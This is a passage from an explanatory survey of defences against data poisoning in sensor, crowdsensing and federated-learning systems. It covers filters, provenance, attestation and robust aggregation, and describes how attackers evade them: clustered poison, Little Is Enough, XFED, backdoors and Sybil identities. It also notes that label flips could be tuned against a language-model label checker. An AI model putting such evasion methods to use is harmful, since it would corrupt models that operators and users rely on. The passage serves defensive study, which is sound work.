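Even in a stable environment, an attacker can design false data to pass a filter. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's method, and who could add false examples amounting to 3% of the clean data. Each filter discarded 5% of the examples in every category. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but their own attacks did, raising a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on a set of emails and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews.

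One technique was to place false examples close together. Six nearly identical examples each have five close neighbours, so the k-NN filter accepts all of them, however far they are from the honest data. A cluster also influences the loss and SVD filters, because a model or pattern fitted to all the data partly adjusts to fit the cluster.

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the false examples need not weaken the attack, at least for an SVM or logistic regression with two categories. If the filter accepts a fixed, convex region of examples for each category, then two distinct false examples, one per category and each repeated as often as necessary, can produce any model that a more varied set could. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it.) Deleting exact duplicates does not help much, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

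The L2 and slab filters are harder to influence, because a few false examples barely move a category's average. Against them, the attacker searches for the most damaging examples that the filter will accept. This is the nested problem from earlier, with the filter's limits built into the set of allowed changes. To save computation, one version of the attack first picks "decoy" parameters, which describe a model that fits the training data well but performs badly on the test data. It then looks for false examples that would make training produce that model. These examples fit the poisoned model, so the defender cannot find them by looking for large errors.

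These results are a worst case, because few attackers would know all the clean data, and the false emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable message. The email data also had 5,116 features, which gave the attacker far more ways to do damage without exceeding the filter's limits. An app that uses a single feature is much easier to protect, as the fidgeting example showed.

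If the k-NN filter measured distances only to trusted examples, false examples could not count as one another's neighbours. But an attacker could still search inside the region that the filter accepts.

Later work has not found a dependable filter of this type. *SAGE* cites another comparison, on a standard set of photographs, in which none of five criteria for selecting clean data was precise enough. Several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. *SAGE* proposes using a small set of verified examples of both clean and poisoned data, on the grounds that investigations of past attacks produce both. This makes sense if attackers reuse their methods, but known poison may be little help in detecting a new attack.

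### Asking a language model to check the labels

Mithsara and colleagues object, much as Lagesse and colleagues do, that filters for wearable data depend on carefully collected datasets that soon go out of date. They instead use the language-model check mentioned earlier. If the model flags a label as not fitting the readings, the system replaces it with the model's label and keeps the recording for training.

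The model receives a prompt to act as an expert and reason step by step, followed by the readings as text. The researchers tried three versions of the prompt: zero-shot, with no labelled examples; one-shot, with one example of each activity; and few-shot, with three. They used ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini on recordings from MotionSense (24 people carrying a phone), HHAR (nine people with various phones and watches) and WISDM (36 people). Each dataset covers six activities. The attack was label flipping, and the result tables list all 30 ways of replacing one activity's label with another's.

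The zero-shot results below show the share of false labels that each model detected, followed by the share it corrected.

| Model | MotionSense | HHAR | WISDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 90%, 20% | 83%, 28% | 97%, 13% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 100%, 97% | 97%, 90% | 100%, 83% |
| Gemini | 90%, 26% | 93%, 32% | 97%, 16% |

(A second table in the paper gives ChatGPT-4's restoration score on HHAR as 83%.)

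The test contained only false labels, so it could not show how often the models would flag correct labels as false. The restoration scores suggest that this is a serious gap. Choosing at random among the other five activities would restore the right label 20% of the time, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini did only slightly better or did worse. They seem to have flagged most labels as false without recognising the activity. A system that used ChatGPT-3.5 to correct the MotionSense labels would have left about four in five of the false labels wrong.

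Examples helped a great deal. With three per activity, all three models detected and corrected every false label in all three datasets. Somebody has to collect and check those examples, so they are a small trusted set. If the environment changes, replacing 18 recordings is much easier than replacing thousands, and this is the method's most promising feature for such settings. However, the researchers did not test such a change. A model that judges labels against a typical walk might well change the injured user's correct labels to "standing".

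For comparison, they trained three conventional classifiers on 40,915 readings per activity: k-nearest neighbours, an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) and TinyBERT (a small language model). K-nearest neighbours matched ChatGPT-4's score of 100% for restoring labels on MotionSense and HHAR, so their figures do not support their conclusion that ChatGPT-4 outperformed these methods on every dataset. ChatGPT-4 had a clearer advantage on WISDM, where k-nearest neighbours scored 63%.

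Once trained, the conventional classifiers returned a result in about 0.01 seconds, although training k-nearest neighbours on MotionSense took about three hours. ChatGPT-4 took 12 to 25 seconds per query. A MotionSense query covered 100 readings, or two seconds of movement, so checking all the data one query at a time would take more than ten times as long as recording it. An operator could send queries in parallel or check only a sample.

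Mithsara and colleagues measured cost by the length of the model's answers, which was roughly 1,700 to 3,100 characters for ChatGPT-4, and gave no price. This measure leaves out the readings and examples in the prompt, so the few-shot version can look cheaper just because its answers were shorter. The researchers acknowledge that sending the readings to an outside company also creates a privacy risk.

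The tests did not include an adaptive attacker. The false labels were fixed in advance, and nobody altered the readings or chose the labels to fool the model. Anyone can query a public language model, so an attacker could try out false labels on it before submitting them. In the zero-shot test on HHAR, ChatGPT-4 missed only one kind of swap, standing labelled as sitting. If it missed that swap consistently, an attacker who submitted only that swap would evade detection despite the 97% detection rate.

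## Judging data by its origin

The filters in the previous section use an example's content or its effect on the model. An operator often also knows where the example came from. A provenance record describes a data point's origin (such as the device, its firmware version, the user's account, the time and the place) and how it has been processed. If a single phone supplied all 25 mislabelled walks in the toy app, these records would link them, even though each walk looks ordinary on its own.

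### What a signature proves

Provenance records are only useful if the attacker cannot forge them. The usual protection is a digital signature, a short code that the device calculates from each reading using a secret key. The operator checks the code with the matching public key. If anyone alters the reading in transit, the code no longer matches, and nobody can calculate a valid new one without the secret key. An attacker could still record a signed reading and send it again later, so the device should sign a counter or timestamp along with each reading.

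The key must also be hard to copy, since it serves as the device's identity. Some chips keep it in hardware that ordinary software cannot read. Others derive it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a value unique to each chip. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes similar cryptographic checks to protect both the training data and the software that trains the model.

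A sensor reading passes through wiring, drivers and memory before an app receives it, so it matters where along that path the protection starts. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites an attack in which a helper service, started through Android's debugging interface, let malicious apps inject false sensor events into other apps. If a phone signed its readings after the false events were injected, it would sign those too.

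Their own design protects the reading much earlier. Once trusted software has set up the sensor, a small hardware controller takes exclusive control of it and encrypts each reading, adding a code that reveals any alteration. The processor releases the reading only after checking that code and a counter. On a prototype with an accelerometer, the whole process took 52 microseconds, nearly all of it spent fetching data from the sensor. But four bytes of measurement became a 24-byte packet, and estimated power use rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts, which would be a serious drawback for a wearable. The protection also ends inside the device, so convincing a remote operator that a reading is genuine takes a further step.

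### An honest sensor in dishonest air

Noori and Shepherd exclude attacks that manipulate the quantity being measured. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, an IBM study by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, describes one such attack. A regulator wants to know how much each chemical in factory emissions harms a city's air, so that it can set limits. It puts gas sensors around every factory and trains a model on their readings and measurements of overall air quality. A factory that emits a lot of one harmful chemical can release some of it beside the sensors when it expects the city's air to be very good. The training data then pair high levels of the chemical with clean air, and the model learns that the chemical does little harm.

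The chemical was in the air, the sensor measured it correctly and the signature is valid. The signature proves which device produced the reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the reading represents the factory's normal emissions. The same problem arises in the earlier examples of a heater beside a thermostat and a phone strapped to a rocking machine. It also affects labels, because a phone can sign a record that its user pressed "standing" but cannot prove that the user was standing.

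Provenance can still help defend against the factory. Its managers can change the air around their own sensors but probably not around other factories' sensors, so the misleading readings will all share an origin. Baracaldo and colleagues use provenance to group data so that if some of the data in a group are poisoned, the rest are likely to be poisoned too.

### Removing one source at a time

When the operator has some trusted data, the method works as follows:

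1. Link every untrusted example to its provenance record.
2. Choose one item in the record, such as the device or the factory, and group the examples that share it.
3. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one of the groups.
4. Test both models on the trusted set.
5. If the model trained without the group does better by more than a threshold, remove that group, then move on to the next.

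Let D be the untrusted data, D_i the group from source i, and a(D, V) the accuracy on the trusted set V of a model trained on D. The operator removes D_i if

a(D \ D_i, V) − a(D, V) > τ,

where D \ D_i means D without D_i, and τ is the threshold. This is the comparison that RONI makes for a single example, applied to everything from one source.

Grouping data by source can let a filter detect the combined effect of many small changes. In the previous section's invented example, malware got 25 false labels past a filter by spreading them over five batches. If the operator had tested everything from that phone together, accuracy would have fallen by 2.5 percentage points, exceeding the one-point limit, and the filter would have rejected all the data, including the malware's 75 correct examples.

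The operator sets the threshold by measuring how much an honest group affects accuracy. In each calibration trial, they replace a random untrusted group with an equal amount of trusted data, train with and without that data, and record the difference in accuracy on the rest of the trusted set. Baracaldo and colleagues ran 20 trials and set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean. If the differences followed a normal distribution, this threshold would wrongly remove about 16% of honest sources, which is a lot when each removal discards everything a device has contributed. They note that an operator can choose a higher threshold, which would remove fewer honest sources but miss more poison.

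When there are thousands of sources, removing one may not noticeably change the model. In that case, the operator can pick 10 to 20 groups at random, train on them with and without the group under test, and average the results over several draws.

How well grouping works depends heavily on which item in the record the operator groups by. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) point out in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* that service providers often deploy many devices of the same type, which may all have the same security flaw. If an attacker exploits a flaw in one firmware version, grouping by device splits the false data into many small groups, while grouping by firmware version keeps them together. The operator therefore has to guess in advance how the attacker will get in. Grouping also needs a link between each example and its source, which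 privacy protection may have removed.

### Results with a trusted set

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on simulated devices that each supplied the same number of examples for training an SVM. They compared it with the version of RONI that calculates its threshold from trusted data, and measured the final accuracy on 5,000 separate unpoisoned examples.

One attack took honest points from an artificial dataset, flipped their labels and moved them closer to the other category. Ten honest devices supplied 1,000 examples and two dishonest ones supplied 200. The method needed at least 100 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and with 380 it produced a model nearly as accurate as one trained only on the honest data. In a second experiment, with ten devices and 300 trusted examples, the number of dishonest devices rose from one to seven. The method still improved accuracy when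 70% of the devices were dishonest, because they could not alter the trusted set, and it generally did better than RONI.

An earlier version of the method had no calibration and removed a group whenever the model did better without it, however slightly. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, tested this version against the same attack. These are the accuracy percentages when each of the ten devices supplied 50 examples.

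| Dishonest devices | No defence | RONI | Grouping by source | Honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

With only one dishonest device, the method was worse than no defence, presumably because it discarded honest devices whose removal raised accuracy slightly. In the other rows it did much better than RONI, but its accuracy remained well below that of training on honest data alone. The results are also erratic, since making 50% of devices dishonest apparently did less harm than making 30% dishonest. With 100 examples per device, the 2017 version did not help once half the devices were dishonest. Calibration may explain why the later version still helped when 70% were dishonest.

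The researchers also used Biggio and colleagues' attack on images of the digits 4 and 0, again with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones. The training set had 120 images, 20 of them poisoned. With 90 trusted images, the smallest number tested, grouping by source greatly improved the classifier, and with 150 its detection was close to perfect. RONI needed at least 120 trusted images to help.

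These trusted sets are large compared with the data they protect. An operator with 150 trusted images and only 100 honest untrusted ones could train on the trusted images alone. The researchers did not include that comparison, so the digit experiment does not show that the untrusted data were worth adding. The method is more useful when trusted data are scarce compared with incoming data, as in the first experiment. As the 2017 study explains, detection was also easier because the dishonest devices sent only poisoned data. An attacker who knew the method could mix in enough honest data to keep a device's overall effect below the threshold.

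The clearest advantage of grouping examples by source is that it is faster than RONI. Given 1,000 examples from ten devices, RONI tests each example separately, while the grouped method runs only ten tests. The saving is roughly proportional to the number of examples per group, and the researchers' timings confirmed that grouping was much faster. Retraining once per source is still a lot of computation for an app with a million users.

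### Filtering without trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for operators who have no trusted data. It randomly splits each source's data between training and evaluation. To test a source, it leaves that source's data out of the evaluation set and compares models trained with and without the source. If the model trained without the source does better, it removes the source's data from both sets.

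Leaving a source's own data out of the evaluation set stops a dishonest source from supporting its own false claims. In a simulation from the 2017 study, one source supplied two sets of false points. The first set lay far from the true boundary and shifted the learned boundary, which then classified the second set as the source wanted. When the source's points stayed in the evaluation set, removing the source from training lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, so it looked honest. When its points were left out, removing it raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. The operator needs provenance to know which evaluation points to leave out.

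But the other dishonest sources remain in the evaluation set, which limits how much poison this version can handle. Baracaldo and colleagues tested it on the digits with 8%, 17%, 25% and 33% of devices dishonest. It improved accuracy at the two lower levels, but at 25% it did no better than no defence. (They claim in their related-work section that it is "still able to help when 25% of the data is corrupted", which contradicts their own results.) If there were 12 devices, as in the other digit experiments, the defence could handle two dishonest ones but not three. The 70% figure for the version with trusted data comes from a different attack on a different dataset, so the two limits are not directly comparable.

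### One device covering for another

Two devices can also work together to defeat this version. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated 200 honest points with one feature, x, where the correct label is usually 1 if x is above zero and 0 if it is below. Device A adds 40 points at x = 5 and device B adds 40 at x = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0. Training on half of all the points puts the boundary at x = 4.54 instead of zero.

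The method next tests A and leaves A's points out of the evaluation set. The model trained with A's data scores 89%. Without A's data, the boundary moves back towards zero and passes B's points at 2.5. The model then correctly labels them 1, but this counts as an error because B labelled them 0. Accuracy falls to 78%, so A appears to be helping and the method keeps it.

The published description gives the total number of points as 240, but 200 + 40 + 40 is 280. If 280 is right, the evaluation set has about 120 points after leaving out A's, and about 20 of them are B's. Scoring all of B's points as wrong lowers the score by about 17 percentage points, which outweighs the gain of about six percentage points from the honest data. The mechanism is sound, although the inconsistent totals make the exact percentages somewhat doubtful.

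B can also frame an honest device. B places false points just beyond the shifted boundary, where the model's predictions disagree with their labels. Removing the honest device's data shifts the boundary further out, past B's points, so measured accuracy rises and the honest device looks poisoned.

B's points resemble ordinary poison in both attacks, so testing B should expose it. Once B is removed, nothing in the evaluation set protects A. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore suggest that whenever the method removes a device, it should retest the devices it had already accepted or removed. They report that their method detects B in this example, but a larger group of devices might be able to protect all its members, and the simulation doesn't cover that.

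Retesting can take a lot of computation. One pass over k devices takes k tests, and each removal can trigger another pass, so the total can grow to about k². For 12 devices that is at most about 144 tests, but for 10,000 phones it could be 100 million. The researchers suggest starting with the devices whose points lie closest to the shifted boundary, since both attacks require points there. This should find the devices sending poisoned data sooner, but it does not change the worst case. The method also assumes an attacker controls a limited number of sources, which may not hold if one person can register many false identities.

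### Proving what a device did

Recent work tries to keep false data out of the training set. It builds on remote attestation, in which protected hardware on a device gives a distant operator signed evidence of what software the device is running.

SLAPP, a system by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, extends this from the software to the data it produces. It uses a protected area found in many inexpensive microcontrollers. To collect a reading, the operator sends a signed request with a new counter value. The protected area checks the request, takes a fingerprint of the device's program memory and lets the expected program read the sensor. It also checks that nobody has altered the stored training data since the last approved step, then signs the fingerprint together with the result. When the device later trains on its stored readings, the operator receives a model update and proof that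 the right program produced it from those readings, but not the readings themselves.

On a prototype electricity meter, a reading took about 0.7 seconds from request to verification, mostly for the fingerprint. Training a small network to forecast electricity use from 120 hourly readings took 3.8 seconds, with 3.1 seconds for the training program and most of the rest for the fingerprint. The system detected all six attacks that the researchers simulated. They claim that it separates poisoned from authentic data with perfect accuracy, but they exclude attacks on the hardware and on the environment being measured. If a factory released a chemical beside the sensor, the resulting readings would therefore pass as authentic. Electricity forecasting also needs no separate labels, because the next hour's reading supplies the right answer, whereas a walking app that asks its users for labels would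 have no such proof that they are correct.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, monitor the training itself. Their system, Sentinel, records which steps the training program takes and how it uses the data, model parameters and errors. The server accepts an update only if the signed record matches correct training. On Raspberry Pi computers, Sentinel slowed training by 9–20% and increased memory use by less than 1%.

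They also simulated 100 devices that each held images from only half of the classes. In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 38.5% of the time with no defence, 28.3% with the best of five methods that filter updates by their content, and never with Sentinel. The last result is unsurprising, because the attack redirected the training program to malicious code, and Sentinel monitors for such redirection. Sentinel protects the dataset once the device has loaded it, but someone could have falsified it before then. The researchers' claim that Sentinel is the most accurate method under attacks meant to cause general damage is doubtful. In one CIFAR-10 test, their table lists 88.5% accuracy for a competing method and 67.4% for Sentinel. The higher figure may be a mistake, since no other method exceeded 69% on CIFAR-10.

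Attestation has an important advantage in a changing environment because it checks how a device produced its data, regardless of whether the data resemble anyone else's. A filter may reject an injured user's walking data as unusual, but attestation can show that the data came from the phone's own accelerometer through the expected software. This rules out interference by malware within the protected part of the process, but someone could still fake a walk by strapping the phone to a machine.

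### When an honest source changes

Source-based filtering lacks this advantage and can unfairly penalise a source that changes alone. With an outdated trusted set, the injured user's walks still appear to lower accuracy, and the operator now removes everything from that phone instead of a single batch. The version without trusted data has a different bias, because it leaves the user's own recordings out of the evaluation, and they may be the only ones that the new data would help to classify. The evaluation therefore counts any harm to other users' results but misses any benefit to the phone's owner. If many users change in the same way, as with the handbags, the evaluation set includes others like them and can show the benefit. For a change that affects one person, it may be better to adapt only that person's copy of the model.

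Moving a sensor causes a different problem. Suppose a city moves a roadside thermometer to a shaded courtyard. Its key and signatures remain valid, but its old and new readings describe different places. If the operator groups readings by device alone, the filter may discard years of good roadside readings together with the new ones. Grouping by device and location avoids this, but the new group starts with very few readings, and the 2017 experiments showed that group size affects the results. The operator also needs a reliable record of the move, which will be missing if someone secretly carries the thermometer into a warm kitchen.

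A replacement sensor may have a new key, which the operator must register before the sensor's data count as authentic. Other designs may not detect a replacement at all. SensorGuard-RV treats the sensor's identity and settings as fixed and leaves them out of its protected packets. If a technician fitted another accelerometer of the same model at a different angle, its readings would pass every check, even though the same movement would now produce different numbers.

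A software update can make an honest device look suspicious. SLAPP's operator compares the device's program memory with an expected copy, so an updated device fails the check until the operator has the new version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which uses attestation for a different purpose, notes that the evidence's reliability depends on the hardware, the vendor and an up-to-date list of approved software. During a gradual update, the operator has to accept several versions at once, possibly including an old one with a known flaw.

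Provenance records also make it less risky to accept a change that might be an attack. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes how an investigator can trace a misclassified input back to the training examples responsible, then use the records to find their source. An operator who has kept the original data could then remove that source's data and retrain the model. This approach would suit a step counter better than a medical alarm, because the investigation can begin only after someone notices that the model has made a harmful mistake.

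## Checking many devices against one another

A thermometer with a valid signature still reports 30°C if someone holds a heater beside it, but comparing its readings with its neighbours' can reveal the manipulation, as in the earlier example of the roadside thermometers. This comparison needs no trusted set, and its baseline changes with the environment. It assumes that most sources are honest and that honest sources resemble one another.

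Any rule that treats all devices alike needs an honest majority. If five thermometers report 15°C and five report 30°C, the rule gives the same answer whichever five are honest, so it cannot be right in both cases. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same point about its own defence, since a malicious majority can define what the server treats as normal. *WeiDetect* (2025), a defence for systems that learn to detect network attacks, makes the stronger assumption that at least two thirds of the participants are honest.

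### Four ways to combine reports

In crowdsensing, the operator combines readings. In federated learning, the server combines model updates, each of which is a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. Four common rules are:

- The mean is the sum of the reports divided by their number.
- The median is the middle report, or the average of the two middle ones if the number is even.
- The trimmed mean discards a set number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest.
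- Krum keeps the one report that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and ignores all the others.

If up to f of the n reports may be false, Krum gives report v_i the score

s_i = Σ ‖v_i − v_j‖²,

where the sum covers the n − f − 2 reports nearest to v_i. It keeps the report with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so ten devices allow for at most three false reports. When the reports are model updates, the median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates.

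Suppose ten honest thermometers read 14.6, 14.7, 14.8, 14.9, 15.0, 15.0, 15.1, 15.2, 15.3 and 15.4°C. An attacker takes over some of them, starting with the coldest, and makes each one report 30°C. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest reports, and Krum uses f = 3.

| False reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 16.54 | 15.08 | 15.05 | 15.0 |
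| 4 | 21.10 | 20.17 | 15.35 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 22.60 | 22.65 | 22.70 | 30.0 |

One false report moves the mean by about 1.5°C and the median by 0.05°C. If the false report were 1,000°C, the mean would rise to 113.5°C and the median would still be 15.05°C. The trimmed mean fails at four false reports because it discards only two of them. With five, the median lies halfway between the warmest honest reading and the false one, so the attacker can move it as far as they like. Krum does worst because five identical false reports are closer together than five honest ones.

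An attacker can also send false readings that are closer to the honest ones. If the four false thermometers all report 15.4°C, the same as the warmest honest one, the mean is 15.26°C, the median 15.35°C and Krum's choice 15.4°C. The robust rules now do slightly worse than the mean, and no individual report looks odd. The error hardly matters for one temperature, but a model has many parameters and trains over many rounds, so small errors in a chosen direction can add up. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of this kind on federated learning, called Little Is Enough. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then shifts each parameter from its mean by a small multiple of its standard deviation.

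Norm-bounding is a simpler safeguard that limits how far any one device can push the model. If an update v has a length ‖v‖ above a limit τ, the server multiplies it by τ/‖v‖. The server then takes the mean of all the updates as usual. The method discards no updates, but it does not stop many small pushes in the same direction.

### Colluding contributors in crowdsensing

In *Unsupervised Learning for Trustworthy IoT*, Banerjee, Giannetsos and colleagues (2018) studied contributors who agree on a false value. Their system has no labelled examples of honest and false reports, so it first sorts reports into "legitimate" and "malicious" using a clustering algorithm, which groups similar data. It then trains a classifier on those labels to sort new reports. When new reports conflict too strongly with the system's current estimate, it clusters the data again and retrains the classifier.

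The attackers start near the truth and move away slowly. At step τ, each one reports

x(τ) = min(x_true + τδ + noise, T),

where δ is a small step and T is the false value they want the system to believe. If the true average speed on a road is 16, the target is 20 and δ is 0.1, they arrive after 40 steps.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 250 drivers reporting their speeds. Honest speeds had an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 2, and between 35% and 45% of the drivers colluded. The clustering was almost perfect when the false average differed from the true one by more than 15%. At a difference of about 10% it was right at least 60% of the time, and for smaller differences it was little better than random guessing. With 40% of drivers colluding and the averages less than 15% apart, three of the four classifiers were about 60% accurate and naive Bayes, the simplest, was below 40%.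 None did noticeably better than accepting every report, which would have been right 60% of the time.

Small false reports do limited damage at first. If 40% of drivers report an average of 17.6 instead of 16, the overall average rises only to 16.64. But if the system accepts these reports and later retrains on them, the attackers can raise the new estimate in the same way, as in the boiling-frog attack.

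Real changes make this harder to prevent. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a temperature that falls from 30°C by day to 16°C at night. A system that rarely repeats the clustering will treat honest evening readings as malicious, while one that repeats it often will learn the attackers' values too. They conclude that concept drift can hide attackers. Their reported tests did not check this with a changing true value, because they compared honest and false reports from fixed distributions. The conclusion rests instead on how similar a slow attack and a slow change look.

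The percentages also depend on what the devices measure. In a test with readings from 40 real sensors at a convention centre, the genuine temperatures averaged 21°C and the false ones 22°C, a difference of only 5%. The classifiers were still 85–90% accurate, perhaps because the false readings were more spread out (a standard deviation of 2°C instead of 1.3°C). Attackers who also matched the spread would probably have been harder to detect.

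### Radio sensors and office computers

An early test of federated learning used ElectroSense, a crowdsensing network whose volunteers monitor radio signals with Raspberry Pi computers. In *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues trained models to recognise malware that falsifies a sensor's radio data. The models used records of about 75 kinds of internal event, such as memory and file use. The researchers collected these records from four real sensors and used them to simulate 12 participants, four for each of three hardware types. They then had up to a third of the participants act maliciously.

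One model learned only normal behaviour and flagged anything else. In one attack, malicious participants trained on malware activity as if it were normal. The model's F1 score falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. When the participants' contributions were combined using the mean, a single attacker among 12 participants lowered a high F1 score to below 70%, and four attackers made the model useless. Using the median instead kept the score above 60% with up to two attackers.

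In another attack, the malicious participants tried to erase the model. Each sent back the previous model multiplied by a factor α, chosen so that all the contributions cancelled out:

K − f + αf = 0,

where K is the number of participants and f the number of attackers. With 12 honest participants and six attackers, α is −2. The mean then comes out near zero, but the median barely moves because two thirds of the values are still honest. In the experiment, the median kept the model working well even with six attackers.

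The other model learned from labelled examples of normal behaviour and malware, and no rule protected it reliably. The trimmed mean was best against false labels, while the median did badly, especially for the older Raspberry Pi 3. When attackers tried to erase this model, three could bring its score below 20% under the mean and trimmed mean. The median did better with four or more attackers, but not well enough to be useful. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the median discarded good updates from the Raspberry Pi 3s, which were a minority with unusual data.

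Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, reports a larger experiment at the security company F-Secure. The model counts how often one program starts another on many computers and gives rare combinations of common programs a high suspicion category. An attacker who plans to use such a combination makes an infected computer report having seen it many times, so that the model will put it in category 1, the ordinary one.

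The researchers used reports from 3,149 computers. With one attacker, the median kept the combination in category 5, and a trimmed mean that dropped the largest half of the counts kept it in category 4 or 5. Dropping only the largest 10% did not work. Five attackers defeated the median and the heavily trimmed mean in almost every case, and ten did so every time.

Ten attacking computers out of 3,149 (0.3%) were enough because the server combined the counts for each pair of programs separately, using only the computers that had reported that pair. At most five honest computers had reported it, so the attackers outnumbered them. A system that learns from many homes to recognise a rare event, such as someone falling, could have the same weakness.

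F-Secure's detector checked each computer's whole report for an unusual share of rare combinations. It found every attacker in groups of five, ten and 20, and missed at most one in a group of 50. It also changed the suspicion categories far less than the median or trimmed mean did, and Patel concludes that those two rules were not worth using for this model. However, the attackers had not designed their reports to evade the new detector, so this test was easier than one with adaptive attackers.

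### Attacks since 2025

Many attacks on robust rules require the malicious devices to exchange information, which is difficult across thousands of phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes this requirement. Each infected device calculates an honest update from its own data and adds a fixed malicious change. The change must be large enough to do damage but small enough to avoid detection, so the device estimates a suitable size from the successive versions of the model that the server sends it. It does not need to know the server's rule.

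Mouri and colleagues report that on six datasets the attack evaded eight defences, five of them robust combination rules, and did more damage than six earlier attacks. They accept that a server with its own trusted data can reduce the damage, but object that the server may not store clients' data in federated learning. This objection is weak if the operator can pay a few volunteers for trusted recordings, although these would go out of date, as any trusted set does.

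The Sentinel tests in the previous section showed that backdoors can also get past defences that filter updates by content. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six backdoor attacks under conditions meant to be more realistic. It simulated 100 clients with different data and uneven connections, 1–10% of them malicious. Each round, the server picked ten clients at random and averaged their updates, with no defence. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, but results on tabular data were mixed. On the Texas100 dataset, the EdgeCase attack remained effective while three others were much less successful. On Purchase100, one attack succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice.

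These results don't show how the median or Krum would have performed, but they may describe many real systems better than tests of robust rules do. Only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer a robust rule such as Krum. Some platforms also support secure aggregation, a kind of encryption that lets the server see only the combined result. This protects users' privacy but stops the server from comparing individual updates.

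### When honest devices look malicious

Robust rules can treat an honest minority like attackers. Suppose ten of the walking app's 100 users walk with a stick, and their phones record a swing of 2.5 instead of 5. Their data look the same as data from ten colluding attackers, and if the server takes the median of all the users' walking averages, those ten have no effect on it.

In the F-Secure trial, the researchers ran their detector for three months on live data from about 40,000 computers a day, with no known poisoning attack under way. It rejected about 40 reports a day, or 0.1%. Most rejections were one-offs from different computers, but the detector rejected a few dozen computers between 10 and 45 times each. The researchers examined 20 of these. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, four ran rare but harmless software, six had recently installed or updated software, and one showed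 nothing abnormal. The other four were faulty or running malicious programs, some for security tests, and the researchers were glad to exclude them. The error rate was therefore very low, but the detector repeatedly rejected some honest machines whose normal work was unusual.

In the ElectroSense study, a detector trained only on Raspberry Pi 4s treated all normal behaviour on a Raspberry Pi 3 as an attack. Krum can do similar harm to a whole model because it keeps one client's update and ignores the rest. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules without any attack, on CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. The mean, trimmed mean and norm-bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%.

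These figures arguably count against Krum rather than against robust rules in general, since norm-bounding and Multi-Krum barely reduce average accuracy. But average accuracy can stay high while accuracy for a small group falls sharply, so an operator should also measure accuracy for that group.

Another response is to check each device only against similar ones, such as a Raspberry Pi 3 against other Raspberry Pi 3s. The honest devices in each group are then more alike, but there are fewer of them, so two attackers make up half of a group of four.

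Using the mean as the combination rule would not be enough to help people who walk with a stick. The average walking swing would be 4.75 and the app's boundary 2.88, still above their swing of 2.5. The mean would bring the boundary below 2.5 only if more than 40% of users walked like them. A larger model could learn both kinds of walk, but for an app this simple, it is more sensible to adapt each user's own copy, as with the injured user. Shejwalkar and colleagues warn that such adjustments do not help if the shared model is badly corrupted, so the operator would still have to protect it.

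### One attacker with many identities

A majority of accounts may not represent a majority of people, because one person can pose as many participants in what is called a Sybil attack. For example, an attacker facing ten honest thermometers can register ten fake ones and control the median. Mouri and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on federated learning, MPAF and PoisonedFL, that rely on fake clients. An attacker can create fake clients cheaply with software that imitates phones. To make up 20% of a system with a million honest phones, an attacker would need 250,000 fakes.

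The usual response is for operators to check who is taking part before they combine any data. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it uses federated learning. Mouri and colleagues agree that such checks limit attacks with fake clients. Signed device identities, described in the previous section, would force an attacker to obtain a real device for each identity.

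Device checks protect a large system well but a small one poorly. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone suitable for an attack at about $25. If a neighbourhood noise map has 12 honest contributors, an attacker could match them with 12 phones for $300. Device checks also do nothing about malware on honest people's phones, since those phones have genuine identities.

Protecting contributors' privacy makes it harder to check devices against one another. Banerjee and colleagues assume a system that hides contributors' identities from the operator but requires signed reports. If contributors can also change pseudonyms freely, the operator cannot tell ten people from one person reporting ten times, so the system must limit how many pseudonyms each device can use at once.

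### How many devices can an attacker control?

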